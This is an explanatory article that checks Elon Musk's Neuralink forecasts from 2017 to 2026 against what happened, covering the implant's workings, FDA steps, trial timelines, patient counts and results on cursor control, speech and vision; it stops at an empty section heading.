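# Elon Musk's Neuralink predictions and what happened, 2017 to 2025

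## What did Musk promise, and how can a promise be checked?

Neuralink is an American company that Elon Musk co-founded in 2016 to develop brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), devices that record or stimulate brain activity and link it to a computer. The company first implanted its device in a person in January 2024, about three years later than Musk had forecast, and paralysed people now use it to control computers. Musk's larger promises, including full movement for the paralysed, sight for the blind and a merger of human minds with artificial intelligence (AI), remain unmet.

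Musk has always given Neuralink two purposes, which Fortune (2022) summarised as treating spinal injuries and brain disorders on the way to a more distant goal of letting people interact with advanced AI through thought alone. Some of his promises depend mostly on surgery and regulators, and others on neuroscience that does not yet exist, so it helps to know how the device works and what the law requires before looking at the dates.

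### How the implant works

Neurons signal to one another with spikes, which are brief electrical pulses. To detect them, an electrode must be within about 60 microns, a little over half the width of a human hair, according to an estimate from Neuralink's first public presentation in July 2019, reported in Inverse's *Neuralink*. Sensors on the scalp are too far away to pick out single neurons, so Neuralink chose surgery. In the company's technical paper, Musk and Neuralink (2019) called microelectrodes the gold standard for recording spikes, but added that nobody had a version suitable for large-scale recording in patients.

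The first patient was Noland Arbaugh, who was paralysed from the neck down after an accident. In *The Merge*, Vance describes Arbaugh's operation on 28 January 2024 in Phoenix, Arizona. A surgeon removed a circular piece of his skull, and a robot then sewed fine threads into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Neuralink says the threads are too thin to insert by hand. They hang from the N1 implant, a coin-sized unit that replaces the missing bone. The N1 has 64 threads with 16 electrodes each, for a total of 1,024. Its battery charges through the skin, and its chips process signals from the brain and send them wirelessly to an app on a computer or phone.

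The app does the last step, called decoding. A spinal injury stops commands from reaching the muscles, but the motor cortex still produces them when the person tries to move or imagines moving. Silverman explains in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that software matches the pattern of spikes to the movement the user intends and turns it into a command for the cursor. MIT Technology Review's *What's new and what isn't about Elon Musk's brain-computer interface* (2019) estimated that basic cursor control needs only about 30 neurons.

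The device Musk showed in 2019 was rather different. "N1" then referred to a single small chip, and Neuralink planned to put four in each patient, with wires under the scalp leading to a battery pod behind the ear.

Everything described so far involves reading from the brain. The electrodes pick up activity that the brain produces anyway, the software makes a statistical guess at the user's intention, and a user who sees the cursor drift can correct it. Writing to the brain means passing a small current through an electrode into the tissue to make neurons fire. To make a person feel a touch or see a shape, the engineer has to know which neurons to activate, how strongly and in what order. Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Secretive Brain Tech Company Debuts a Sophisticated Neural Implant* reported that Neuralink also wanted to do this, by stimulating the cortex to supply touch or vision.

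Controlling a cursor only requires reading signals from the brain, but giving a blind person sight requires writing signals into it. Replaying a memory or passing a thought from one brain to another would presumably require both, and a far better understanding of how brains encode memories and thoughts. Success with cursor control is therefore weak evidence that the other promises are close to being fulfilled.

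### What other groups had already done

People with paralysis were moving cursors by thought long before Neuralink existed. From about 2004, Cyberkinetics, a company with roots at Brown University and the University of Utah, tested its BrainGate system in volunteers. Academic teams continued the work after the company sold the technology. BrainGate used the Utah array, a rigid grid that can scar the surrounding tissue and so weaken the signal, according to Scientific American. Andrew Schwartz of the University of Pittsburgh, who had enabled two paralysed people to control a robotic arm, told MIT Technology Review that his subjects could not take the equipment home, partly because a thick cable plugged into their heads.

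Synchron, a rival company, got rid of the cable in a different way. Its Stentrode is a mesh tube with electrodes that doctors slide up through the jugular vein into a blood vessel beside the motor cortex, without opening the skull. Human trials began in August 2019, a month after Neuralink's presentation. Two people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, learned to text and type with at least 92% accuracy, though they used an eye tracker to move the cursor.

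Neuralink's contribution was mostly engineering. Its wireless implant has many more electrodes than the Utah array, and they sit on flexible threads. A robot helps to install the implant, and people can use it at home. Andrew Hires of the University of Southern California told MIT Technology Review that the company had combined cutting-edge parts in ways that academic teams had struggled to manage. The electrode count is less of a lead than it looks. Kip Ludwig, a former programme director at the US National Institutes of Health, said in Reuters' *U.S. regulators rejected Elon Musk's bid to test brain chips in humans* that other firms planned similar numbers, and that experts still disagreed over whether more electrodes would help patients much.

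A paralysed person moving a cursor with an N1 implant is good evidence about Neuralink's engineering. An ability would count as new if no earlier implant had given it to anyone, or if its speed and reliability were well beyond what earlier users had reached.

### From a first test to a sale

In the United States a company cannot put a new implant into people, or sell it, without the consent of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The usual path has four steps:

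1. The company applies for an investigational device exemption, which is permission to test an unapproved device in people.
2. Under that exemption it runs an early feasibility study, a small trial that checks initial safety and basic function.
3. With further FDA consent it runs a pivotal trial, which is meant to supply the evidence of safety and effectiveness for a sales application.
4. It applies for permission to sell.

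News reports of "FDA approval" can refer to any of these steps. Silverman cautions that clearance for a pivotal trial is not approval of the implant, and that even a successful trial does not automatically lead to sales.

Permission to start a device trial often comes quickly. The FDA must answer an application within 30 days, and it told Reuters in 2023 that it had approved about two-thirds of these applications at the first attempt over the previous three years. Getting from a trial to a product on sale takes far longer. NeuroPace, which makes an epilepsy implant, got permission to sell it 16 years after the company's launch. In KQED's *Elon Musk's Latest Startup Wants to Test Brain-Reading Sensors in Paralyzed Patients*, Ryan Stellar, who worked on regulatory software for life-science companies, guessed that Neuralink would need a trial of 100 to 1,000 people and at least two years of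 observation before it could sell anything.

The FDA gives Breakthrough Device designation to novel devices for serious conditions, and the company gets faster feedback while it develops the product. People sometimes mistake the designation for a kind of approval, but it does not permit a trial or a sale, or mean that the FDA has judged that the device works, so it is not on this list. Neuralink said it received the designation in July 2020, but the FDA rejected its application for a human trial in 2022.

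### The promises

Musk's first dated promises about Neuralink are from 2017. *No, Elon Musk can't put chips into people's brains* (Daniel, 2023) traces one to an article on Tim Urban's blog Wait But Why, that within four years Neuralink would have a device on the market that helped with "certain severe brain injuries". Inverse reports another from April of that year, that people without disabilities might have to wait eight to ten years for an implant. At the 2019 presentation, Musk talked about telepathy and symbiosis with AI. KQED reported that he also mentioned in passing a goal of typing by thought at 40 words a minute.

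Musk later added to these promises. Reuters dates the one about memories to a company event in 2020. Taipei Times (2022) reported the goals of movement and sight from an event in November 2022, though Neuralink only "might" pursue sight. Levy (2023) collected the later forecasts for a first human trial in *Factbox-Elon Musk's missed deadlines for FDA approval of Neuralink brain-chip trials*. *Musk Says Neuralink Will Begin 'High-Volume' Production of Brain Implants*, from Medical Design & Development, gives the production target for 2026.

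| Promise | Year | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A product on the market for some severe brain injuries | 2017 | 2021 |
| An implant for people without disabilities | 2017 | 2025 to 2027 |
| A first human patient | 2019 | End of 2020 |
| Typing by thought at 40 words a minute | 2019 | None |
| Telepathy | 2019 | None |
| The option of merging with AI | 2019 | None |
| Saving and replaying memories | 2020 | None |
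| Human trials (later forecasts) | 2021 and 2022 | End of 2021, end of 2022, then mid-2023 |
| Movement for paralysed people | 2022 | None |
| Sight for blind people | 2022 | None |
| Phone use by paralysed people that is faster than able-bodied users manage | 2023 or earlier | None |
| High-volume production and almost fully automated surgery | 2025 | 2026 |

Musk's more ambitious promises are less likely to have dates. The main exception is his 2017 estimate for people without disabilities.

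### Scoring a promise

Checking a promise takes five pieces of information: the exact words, the date Musk said them, any hedge or condition, the deadline, and what happened. Where Musk gave a range of years, it seems fair to use the later end. The result is then one of five verdicts:

- Met: the event happened by the deadline.
- Met late: it happened, but after the deadline.
- Missed and still unmet: the deadline has passed and the event had not happened by December 2026.
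- Deadline not yet reached.
- No deadline given: the promise can come true but can never be late, so all one can ask is how far the ability has come.

A deadline still counts when it is hedged. Someone who says "I hope to finish by Friday" has told you roughly when they expect to finish, and if they miss many such dates, you learn to discount the next one. But missing a date they only hoped to meet is an error of optimism, not a broken commitment as it would be if they had guaranteed the date.

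On 16 July 2019, for example, Musk said, "We hope to have this, aspirationally, in a human patient" before the end of 2020. He then added, "So this is not far." The forecast was hedged twice, with "hope" and "aspirationally", and it depended on FDA approval. Musk acknowledged that evening that federal approval for such devices was hard to get, Euronews reported. Max Hodak, then Neuralink's president, said the company had not begun to seek it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk-backed Neuralink unveils brain-implant technology*. Scientific American called the target extremely ambitious at the time.

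From 16 July 2019 to the end of 2020 is about 17.5 months. From the same day to Arbaugh's operation on 28 January 2024 is about 54.4 months. Dividing the actual wait by the forecast wait gives

54.4 ÷ 17.5 ≈ 3.1

so the first patient took roughly three times as long as Musk had hoped. The verdict is met late, by about three years and one month.

Some of the coverage makes the forecast sound firmer than it was. Dawn's *Musk shows off progress on interface linking human brains to computers* (2019) quoted Musk's sentence but left out "aspirationally". Dezeen's *Elon Musk's Neuralink implant will "merge" humans with AI* kept the word "hope" in its text but not in its heading, "First tests on humans by end of 2020". In 2023, Daniel wrote that Musk had been "promising that human trials would begin in 2020".

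Levy changed the event itself, writing that Musk was aiming for regulatory approval of human trials by the end of 2020, which is an earlier milestone than a device in a patient. Neuralink announced the FDA's permission for its first human study on 25 May 2023 (Fortune, 2023), about 46.3 months after the forecast. Measured against that date, the ratio falls from 3.1 to 2.6, and the delay from about 37 months to 29. Musk's own words were about a human patient, so the larger figures are the right ones.

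## When did human trials begin, and how far have they got?

Neuralink's first human trial began in January 2024, after Musk had forecast one at least six times. By late November 2026 more than 30 people had the implant and the FDA had cleared a larger trial, but the device was still not on sale.

### The forecasts of a first trial

On 7 May 2020, ten months after the July 2019 forecast, Musk told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Neuralink "may be able to implant a neural link in less than a year", adding "I think", according to Futurism. Fortune (2020) also included "I think" but used "would" instead of "may".

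In February 2021 Musk tweeted that, if things went well, "we might be able to do initial human trials later this year". On 6 December 2021 (the date given in Becker's Healthcare's *Elon Musk's Neuralink implants could help patients with spinal cord injuries*), he moved the target to 2022. *Inside Neuralink, Elon Musk's mysterious brain chip startup* (Kahn and Vanian, 2022) quotes him as saying "we hope to have this in our first humans", meaning people with severe spinal cord injuries, "next year, pending FDA approval". He repeated the target in April 2022, using the word "aspirationally", according to Reuters.

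Musk made the last forecast at a company event on 30 November 2022, when he said talks with the FDA had gone well enough to aim for human trials within six months (Vance, 2022, *Musk's Neuralink plans to embed coin-sized computer brain implants into human patients*). He posted afterwards that the device was ready and that "timing is a function of working through the FDA approval process".

The table compares each forecast with the actual wait until Arbaugh's operation on 28 January 2024. Reuters gives only the month for the forecasts of February 2021 and April 2022, so those waits start from the middle of the month.

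| Date of forecast | Deadline | Forecast wait (months) | Actual wait (months) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 May 2020 | 7 May 2021 | 12.0 | 44.7 | 3.7 |
| February 2021 | End of 2021 | 10.5 | 35.4 | 3.4 |
| 6 December 2021 | End of 2022 | 12.8 | 25.7 | 2.0 |
| April 2022 | End of 2022 | 8.5 | 21.5 | 2.5 |
| 30 November 2022 | End of May 2023 | 6.0 | 13.9 | 2.3 |

The ratio rose from 3.1 for the July 2019 forecast to 3.7 in May 2020, but from December 2021 it stayed between 2.0 and 2.5. In July 2019 Musk put the first patient 17.5 months away, and almost 29 months later he still put it nearly 13 months away.

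Whether Musk's November 2022 forecast came true on time depends on which event he was predicting. Reuters described it in one place as a device in humans within six months and in another as FDA permission by spring. The FDA cleared the trial on 25 May 2023, five days before the six months ran out, so if the forecast was for permission, it would be the only one of his five forecasts met on time. If it was for a device in humans, all five were met late, since the first implant came eight months after the clearance.

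### Why the first trial came late

Seven current and former employees told Reuters in March 2023 that Neuralink did not apply to the FDA until early 2022. The deadlines of end of 2020, May 2021 and end of 2021 had passed by then, so slow FDA review cannot be the main reason Neuralink missed them. Regulation still took up some of the time, because a company needs animal data before it can apply, and Musk said in February 2021 that Neuralink was in close contact with the agency.

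The FDA rejected the application. Its letter listed dozens of "deficiencies", some of them minor, and employees described these main safety concerns:

- The implant has a lithium battery that charges remotely. The FDA wanted animal studies showing that it was very unlikely to fail, because a stray current could damage brain tissue.
- The threads might migrate to other parts of the brain. Victor Krauthamer, a former FDA official, said that moving wires can cause inflammation, impair brain function and rupture blood vessels.
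- Surgeons might not be able to remove the device without harming the brain. A Neuralink engineer said in public that the threads come out easily, but several employees thought animal studies did not support this.

The agency also worried about overheating. A first rejection is not unusual, since the FDA turns down about a third of such applications at first. It told Reuters that a second review raised the share approved to 85%.

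Musk gave little hint of this in public. In December 2021, shortly before the application, he called Neuralink's safety standards "substantially higher than what the FDA requires", Teslarati reported. At the November 2022 event he said the company had submitted "most of our paperwork". He did not mention the rejection, which was not public until Reuters reported it, or say that the six-month forecast depended on fixing a long list of safety problems.

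Former employees put much of the blame on Musk's deadlines. Kahn and Vanian spoke to about half a dozen of them, most of whom wanted to stay anonymous, for *Neuralink former employees say Elon Musk applies relentless pressure* (2022). Engineers sometimes had to settle questions such as electrode design before animal studies had produced the relevant data. Those studies take months or years, and the engineers were under pressure to act in days or weeks. "Basic science is basically slow," said Tim Hanson, a founding team member who left in 2018. Staff could not blame suppliers for delays, even when the delays were outside their control, and one person described Musk's companies as "driven by fear".

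Sources gave Reuters similar accounts a year later. According to one, executives told Musk in late 2020 or early 2021 that his timeline was unrealistic, and he replied that he would make the FDA understand the need for fast approvals. The company also turned down an offer of help from the National Institutes of Health, whose programme gives firms access to experts on FDA approval.

These accounts come mostly from anonymous people, some of whom may have left on bad terms, and Musk and Neuralink did not respond to either outlet. The accounts are good evidence that people inside the company thought the dates were unrealistic, but weaker evidence that the pressure caused the delay, because the pressure may have sped up the engineering even if it hurt the application.

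In May 2020, Musk moved the deadline from the end of 2020 to May 2021. Neurotech Reports' *New Details Emerge on Neuralink and Kernel Efforts* called the change easy to understand given the disruption from COVID-19. That seems fair as an explanation for the change, but Musk already knew about the pandemic when he made the new forecast, which was the least accurate of all his forecasts.

Musk also made the December 2021 forecast conditional on FDA approval, which did not come in time. But the main uncertainty was whether the device would satisfy the FDA, and Neuralink was better placed than any outsider to judge that. The agency was not blocking brain implants in general, since it gave Synchron permission for a US trial in 2021. Synchron probably had an easier case to make, however, because its device does not require open brain surgery.

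The best defence is probably that the work was hard for everyone. Gene Civillico, a neurophysiologist who had worked at the FDA, told Reuters that devices like Neuralink's did not yet exist "because it's a hard problem", not for lack of money or thought. About seven and a half years from founding to first patient does not look slow for a new brain implant. The difficulty explains why the trial took until 2024, but not why Musk kept expecting it within about a year.

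Musk seems to have believed his own dates. In an undated document, the company hoped to have FDA permission to test ten people in December 2021, and in another, from autumn 2022, it hoped to have it on 7 March 2023. The second date was only 11 weeks too early.

### From one patient to more than 30

The American trial, called PRIME, is an early feasibility study. Arbaugh was its only patient for about six months. ElonX's *Neuralink statistics*, a fan-run page that collects announcements by the company and its patients, dates the second operation to July 2024 and the third to November 2024. Musk confirmed the second operation on the Lex Fridman Podcast in summer 2024 (*Transcript for Elon Musk*).

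| Date | People in Neuralink's trials |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | 1 |
| End of 2024 | 3 |
| September 2025 | 12 |
| 28 January 2026 | 21 |
| 25 November 2026 | More than 30 |

The figures for September 2025 and January 2026 are the company's own, as Reuters reported them, and so is the latest one.

Part of the growth came from abroad. Canada approved Neuralink's first trial outside the United States in November 2024, and surgeons in Toronto implanted the first Canadian patient nine months later, on 27 August 2025. The gap between permission and first operation had been about eight months in the United States, so forecasts that treat permission as the last step tend to be too early. Britain moved faster, with its trial opening at the end of July 2025 and the first operation taking place in London that October. By the end of the year, ElonX counted ten patients in the United States, seven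 in Britain and two in Canada.

The pace then seems to have dropped. Neuralink added nine people in the five months or so to January 2026, and only a few more than nine in the following ten months, if "30+" means the low thirties. The company has not published an exact count.

### Forecasts of implant numbers

Neuralink gave investors a plan for its operations in 2023. *The costs behind Elon Musk's Neuralink clinical trials*, a Becker's Healthcare summary of a Bloomberg report, lists 11 planned operations in 2024, 27 in 2025, 79 in 2026 and 499 in 2027, with 22,204 by 2030. ElonX counted 3 actual operations in 2024 and 16 in 2025. The plan adds up to 117 people by the end of 2026, about three to four times as many as Neuralink had reported by late November.

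Musk's short-term forecasts were also too high. In the summer of 2024, when two patients had implants, he told Fridman he hoped to reach ten by the end of the year, depending on regulators. Neuralink added one more patient that year and reached ten in August 2025.

In January 2025 Musk announced plans for about 20 to 30 more implants that year, according to Fortune's *Musk says Neuralink implanted third patient with brain device* (2025). Ungar (2025), in *Elon Musk says another patient got a Neuralink brain implant*, reported this as something the company "hopes" to do. ElonX counted 16, which is below even the lower figure. The company's own numbers also show a shortfall, with an increase of 18, from 3 people to 21, by 28 January 2026, four weeks after the year ended. The total passed 23 at some point in 2026, so the company met the lower figure late. This was still one of Musk's better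 forecasts, at about 80% of the lower figure.

Musk's longer-range predictions are much further from being met. In July 2024 he wrote that "Over 1000 is achievable in 2026", which Teslarati called very optimistic. Benzinga's *Elon Musk Says Over 1,000 Neuralink Chip Implantations 'Achievable In 2026'* treated the number as a target, although "achievable" means only that it is possible. With weeks left in the year, the total is about 3% of that number. Teslarati also reported in 2024 that Musk expected hundreds of users within a few years, tens of thousands within five and millions within ten. The deadlines for the two larger figures fall in 2029 and 2034.

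On 31 December 2025 Musk promised "high-volume production" and "a streamlined, almost entirely automated surgical procedure in 2026". The Debrief quotes the post in full, but Reuters' *Neuralink plans 'high-volume' brain implant production by 2026, Musk says* (2026) leaves out "almost". Surgeons would no longer have to remove part of the dura, the tough membrane around the brain, because the threads would pass through it.

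Musk did not say how many devices "high-volume" means. Carolina Aguilar, who runs the rival company INBRAIN Neuroelectronics, told The Debrief that she took it to mean hundreds of implants a year, moving towards the low thousands. Neuralink implanted perhaps a dozen people between January and late November 2026. The patient count does not quite settle whether Musk was right, because Neuralink could in principle build many more devices than it implants, and the deadline is the end of December. But high-volume use in 2026 was never likely, because an unapproved device can only go into people in trials, and Neuralink's trials have been small.

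Neuralink's later projections to investors put large numbers of operations slightly further off. In 2025 documents, which Reuters described citing a Bloomberg report, the company expected US approval in 2029 for Telepathy, its system for controlling a computer, with 2,000 operations a year at that point and 20,000 a year by 2031.

### LINK and the promise of a product

On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the FDA had cleared LINK, which it calls the first US pivotal trial of an implantable BCI. LINK will test the N1 implant in adults with severe paralysis from ALS. It will assess whether they can control digital devices by thought (for instance, to move a cursor, type or operate assistive equipment) well enough to be more independent in daily life, according to Faisal (2026) in *Neuralink Wins FDA Approval for First US Pivotal Brain-Implant Trial*.

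Neuralink is enrolling volunteers and expects to run the trial at several American hospitals. It has not said how many people will take part or how long the trial will last, so outsiders cannot tell when results are due. Silverman notes that people with ALS must still pass the company's screening to take part.

The clearance only lets Neuralink run a pivotal trial to collect evidence. The company would still have to apply to sell the implant, and the FDA could refuse. Any approval might also be limited to people with ALS, the only condition LINK covers. Of the 11 patients whose diagnosis ElonX lists, 7 have spinal cord injuries, and Neuralink may need more evidence before it can sell the implant to people with those injuries.

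In April 2017, Musk aimed to have a product on the market for certain severe brain injuries in about four years, and LINK is the closest Neuralink has come to that. By April 2021, the company had not implanted a device in anyone or applied for permission to do so. It missed the deadline, and more than nine and a half years after the forecast it still has nothing on sale. If approval comes in 2029, as the investor documents project, the wait will have been about 12 years, three times the forecast. Even then, the product would not quite match Musk's words, because ALS is a degenerative disease, not a brain injury.

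## Has the implant restored movement, speech or sight?

Neuralink's implant has let paralysed people control computers quickly, and has let at least two of them operate a robotic arm, but it has not moved anyone's own limbs. In the company's speech trial, a person with ALS has produced words at about half the speed of conversation. Neuralink had not announced giving anyone a vision implant by early December 2026.

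### Movement: the promises

On 9 April 2021, Musk tweeted that Neuralink's first product would let someone with paralysis "use a smartphone with their mind faster than someone using thumbs" (SlashGear, *Elon Musk Makes Bold Promises About Neuralink Interface*). In a follow-up tweet, he wrote that later versions would send signals from implants in the brain to implants in the body, enabling "paraplegics to walk again" (Futurism, *Elon In My Mind*).

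He repeated both ideas at the company event on 30 November 2022. According to a transcript on VoiceTube, he first described people with almost no muscle control using a phone "faster than someone who has working hands". He then said it would be even better "to bridge the connection", with one implant reading commands from the motor cortex and others in the spinal cord passing them on below a broken neck. Fortune (2022) quoted him as confident that "it is possible to restore full-body functionality" to someone with a severed spinal cord. He said only that this was possible, not when Neuralink would do it.

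### Controlling a computer

Neuralink tests cursor control with a grid of squares, in which the user has to click on one target after another. BCI researchers usually turn the result into bits per second with this formula:

bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct clicks − wrong clicks) ÷ seconds

N is the number of squares. On a grid of 900 squares, each correct click is worth about 9.8 bits, so a score of 8 means about 49 more correct clicks than wrong ones a minute. Each wrong click cancels out a correct one, so people can't score well by clicking wildly.

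Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024) reports that Arbaugh scored 4.6 in his first research session, which the company called a world record for a person using a BCI, and had reached 8.0 by May 2024. His later best was 9.51, according to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*. Another participant, Nick, passed 10 within his first week. Able-bodied people using a mouse score 8 to 10, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), which summarises a company report. In October 2026 Neuralink announced a record of 11.32, which it credited to software trained on 50,000 hours of unlabelled brain recordings. It said the same method kept decoders working for weeks without recalibration.

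These are the company's own figures, but they are much higher than those of other groups. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, reported 2.90 bits per second for a man with ALS at the University of California, Davis. His electrodes were in the speech area of the motor cortex, but the researchers described his score as comparable to results from the hand area. Neuralink's record is almost four times as high. People had already moved cursors by thought, but Neuralink's users seem to be the first to do it as fast as a person with a mouse.

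Before his operation, Arbaugh operated a tablet with a stick held in his mouth. A carer had to put the stick in place, and he could use it only when sitting upright. With the implant he can use a laptop while lying in bed, and he has played chess, Civilization VI and Mario Kart. In one week of early 2024 he used the implant for 69 hours, about half of them in research sessions. He has since gone back to studying, for a degree in neuroscience.

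The second participant, Alex Conley, was a mechanic before he broke his neck. He moved a cursor within five minutes of connecting the implant. On the second day he used design software to make a 3D-printed mount for his implant charger, according to Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* of August 2024. He also plays the shooting game Counter-Strike. His mouth-operated joystick couldn't move the character and aim at the same time, so he now aims with the implant and moves with the joystick.

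Bradford Smith, the third participant, has ALS and cannot speak. He had depended on an eye tracker to communicate, but it worked poorly in bright light (The Debrief, 2025). The implant lets him control a computer without a camera tracking his eyes, which probably matters more to him than a high score on the grid.

Neuralink's users can match people using a mouse, but Musk's 2021 promise about phones compared them with people using their thumbs, and the company does not seem to have published a test of that. The closest evidence is a Tesla North report that by January 2026 participants had reached 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements, which the software mapped to a keyboard. That meets the typing goal Musk mentioned in 2019, but many people type faster with their thumbs, so it does not settle whether Neuralink has kept the 2021 promise.

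### The threads that came loose

Arbaugh's results are more surprising because some of the implant's threads pulled back out of his brain in the weeks after surgery. His score fell from about 8 to about 2. Neuralink said only that "a number of threads" had retracted, but Arbaugh put the share at about 85%, according to Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient*. He asked whether Neuralink could remove, fix or replace the device, and its medical team told him they would rather gather more information than operate on his brain again.

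The company changed the software instead. It made three changes:

- The recording algorithm became more sensitive to the combined activity of groups of neurons.
- The decoder became better at turning those signals into cursor movements.
- The on-screen interface became easier to use.

Arbaugh's score then rose past its earlier peak. Musk said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that only "10, 15%" of the electrodes were working at the time, which would be roughly 100 to 150 of the 1,024. This somewhat supports the experts who doubted that adding electrodes would help patients much, at least for moving a cursor. Producing speech or controlling a robotic hand may well require more electrodes.

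This showed that Neuralink had not solved the problem of keeping the threads in place, although it was not the migration within the brain that the FDA had feared.

During Conley's operation, surgeons reduced the brain's movement and left a smaller gap between the implant and the brain's surface. Neuralink reported the following month that it had seen no thread retraction. Even when threads stay in place, some electrodes may not provide a signal. Musk estimated that about 400 of Conley's 1,024 electrodes were providing one, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. That is around three or four times as many as Arbaugh had.

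### Moving a machine and moving a body

Conley was also the first Neuralink participant to control a robotic arm, in a separate feasibility study called CONVOY. He thinks about moving his own arm left or right, the software turns that into a command, and the robot calculates its joint positions. His surgeon's hospital, Barrow Neurological Institute, says he can turn on a light switch, open a door or move an object in front of him (*Barrow Patient Begins to Reclaim Independence With Neuralink Robotic Arm*). In October 2025 Neuralink posted that Nick, who has lost the use of his arms to ALS, could feed himself with a robotic arm (post reproduced in Supercar Blondie's *Neuralink patient feeds himself with brain-controlled robot arm*).

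This is useful, but Schwartz's patients in Pittsburgh had controlled a robotic arm years earlier. Independent use in daily life is still CONVOY's long-term aim. The hospital describes day after day of practice sessions, with Neuralink's engineers retraining the models overnight.

Conley remains paralysed from the neck down. For him to move his own hand, a device would have to stimulate his spinal cord or muscles as well as read his brain signals. He would probably also need some sense of touch and of where his hand is, since it is hard to hold a cup without feeling it.

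Neuralink was working on a spinal implant in 2022, but the company's list of updates, which goes back to 2019, has no entry about one being implanted in a person. The idea is reasonable, since in 2023 a Swiss team helped a man with a partial spinal injury walk more naturally by linking implants over his brain to a stimulator on his spinal cord. A severed cord is harder to treat because none of the original connection remains.

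Nobody has yet regained movement through a Neuralink device. Loupia (2026), in *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*, reported on 1 November that Musk hoped to give paralysed people back the use of their hands and legs within a few years. Until then, he had set no deadline for this promise.

### Speech

The goal of restoring speech came mostly from Neuralink and was not among Musk's main early promises. The company received Breakthrough Device designation for it in May 2025 and later set a target of 140 words a minute, about the speed of conversation, but gave no deadline.

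A speech implant works like cursor control, except that it reads the motor cortex's commands for the lips, tongue and larynx. In the system Card and colleagues tested, a neural network estimated every 80 milliseconds which speech sound the man was attempting. A language model then picked the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000, and a synthetic version of his old voice could read them out. These systems work best when the user is actively trying to speak, so headlines about turning thoughts into speech are a little misleading.

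Neuralink's speech trial, VOICE, had at least three participants by September 2026, when the company released a video of the third, a man with ALS named Terry (Quintet, 2026, *ALS Patient Speaks Again After Neuralink Turns His Thoughts Into Spoken Words*). Neuralink published its first figures in late October. One participant had reached 75 words a minute in the first week of use, with 5.8% of words wrong.

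The trial will enrol about six people who have lost the ability to communicate because of ALS, stroke or spinal injury, the Chinese technology site IT Home (2026) reported. It is meant mainly to test safety, measured by harm from the device or surgery over 12 months. Speech performance is a secondary measure.

The best published result from another group came from Davis, where the participant, Casey Harrell, used his system at home for nearly two years.

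| | Neuralink (VOICE) | University of California, Davis |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 75 words a minute | 56 words a minute on average in daily life |
| Words wrong | 5.8% | In copying tests, under 1% at 31 words a minute and 3.5% at 50 |
| Evidence | One person's first week | One person, more than 3,800 hours |
| Connection | Wireless, under the skin | Cables through the skin |
| Publication | Conference abstract | Full paper in *Nature Medicine* |

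Neuralink's figure is faster, but hard to interpret. 江流川 (2026), in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* ("Musk, who got an ALS patient to speak, is not yet in first place"), points out that Neuralink has not said whether 75 words a minute was a peak or an average, or whether the participant knew the test sentences in advance. That speed would not be a record either, since a team at the University of California, San Francisco, reported 78 words a minute in 2023. Neuralink's error rate is more impressive, since a Stanford team using a vocabulary of the same size got 23.8% of words wrong that year, about four times Neuralink's rate.

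Harrell's record is much stronger evidence that someone can live with a speech implant. He communicated more than 183,000 sentences and kept a full-time job. He rated about 92% of the sentences, including those he had corrected, as at least mostly right. The drawback is that his carers had to connect him to a cart of computers, which took about 20 minutes a day. Neuralink's wireless implant should avoid most of that.

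Other companies are also developing implants that sit entirely under the skin. One of them, the American company Paradromics, announced in September 2026 that the first participant to receive its speech implant had chosen her own words in a live phone call with her grandchildren.

### Sight: how Blindsight would work

Blindsight is Neuralink's planned vision implant. A processor would convert images from a camera into patterns of electrical pulses and send the patterns wirelessly to an implant in the visual cortex, the part of the brain that handles sight. The pulses would make the user see spots of light, called phosphenes, without using the eyes or optic nerves.

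The first images would be crude. If an implant had as many electrodes as the N1 and each produced a single separate spot, the user would see 1,024 points, equivalent to a picture 32 pixels wide and 32 high. The real result would probably be worse, because some electrodes fail and neighbouring spots can blur together. The spots, called phosphenes, also do not line up like pixels on a screen, so engineers have to find out from each user where every spot appears. Musk has compared the early resolution to Atari graphics, but has also said that it could eventually exceed natural vision.

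Blindsight also has to write to the brain. AI Shift News' *Neuralink Blindsight* reports that in October 2026 the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman called writing to the brain, rather than reading from it, the biggest problem in the field.

### Sight: the promises and the deadline

At the November 2022 event, Musk said of people born blind that "we believe we can still restore vision" (Reuters' *Elon Musk expects Neuralink's brain chip to begin human trials*). This is the hardest version of the promise to keep, because in people who have never seen, the visual cortex develops without visual input and takes on other work, such as processing touch and sound. Stimulating it might produce spots of light, but it is not known whether an adult could learn to recognize objects from them.

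In March 2024 Musk posted that Blindsight was already working in monkeys. A monkey that looks towards a phosphene, a spot of light produced by stimulating the brain, has presumably noticed something, but it cannot report whether it sees a shape or a flicker. In September 2024 the FDA gave Blindsight Breakthrough Device designation, which does not authorize implanting it in people.

Musk set the first real deadline in June 2025, when he said the first vision implants would follow in "the next six to 12 months", or by June 2026 at the latest. AI Shift News found no public record of a human implant by 11 October. It also found that the old clip had gone viral in late September as if it were new, and that a fake news site had invented a blind cat called Kaya and claimed Neuralink had cured it.

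Musk has since attributed the delay to regulators. In January 2026 he said Neuralink was ready to start human trials once it had approval. *Elon Musk says Neuralink's Blindsight device is ready to restore sight* (Edwards, 2026) reported in early November that he called the device "ready from an engineering standpoint". *Elon Musk says Neuralink is ready to cure blindness* (Tom's Hardware) reported that in the same period he again promised sight to people who "have never seen".

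Musk may be right, but he said much the same about the N1 in November 2022, after the FDA had already rejected it and 14 months before the first human implant. Outsiders cannot tell whether the agency is being slow this time or has asked for more evidence.

On 3 December 2026 Musk said the first Blindsight implant was coming soon. *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon* (zhangguanghua, 2026) predicts it before the end of the year, though that is the site's own guess. By 5 December Neuralink had not announced one. The June 2025 forecast is now at least five months overdue. The broader promise of sight for blind people has no deadline.

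### Other vision implants

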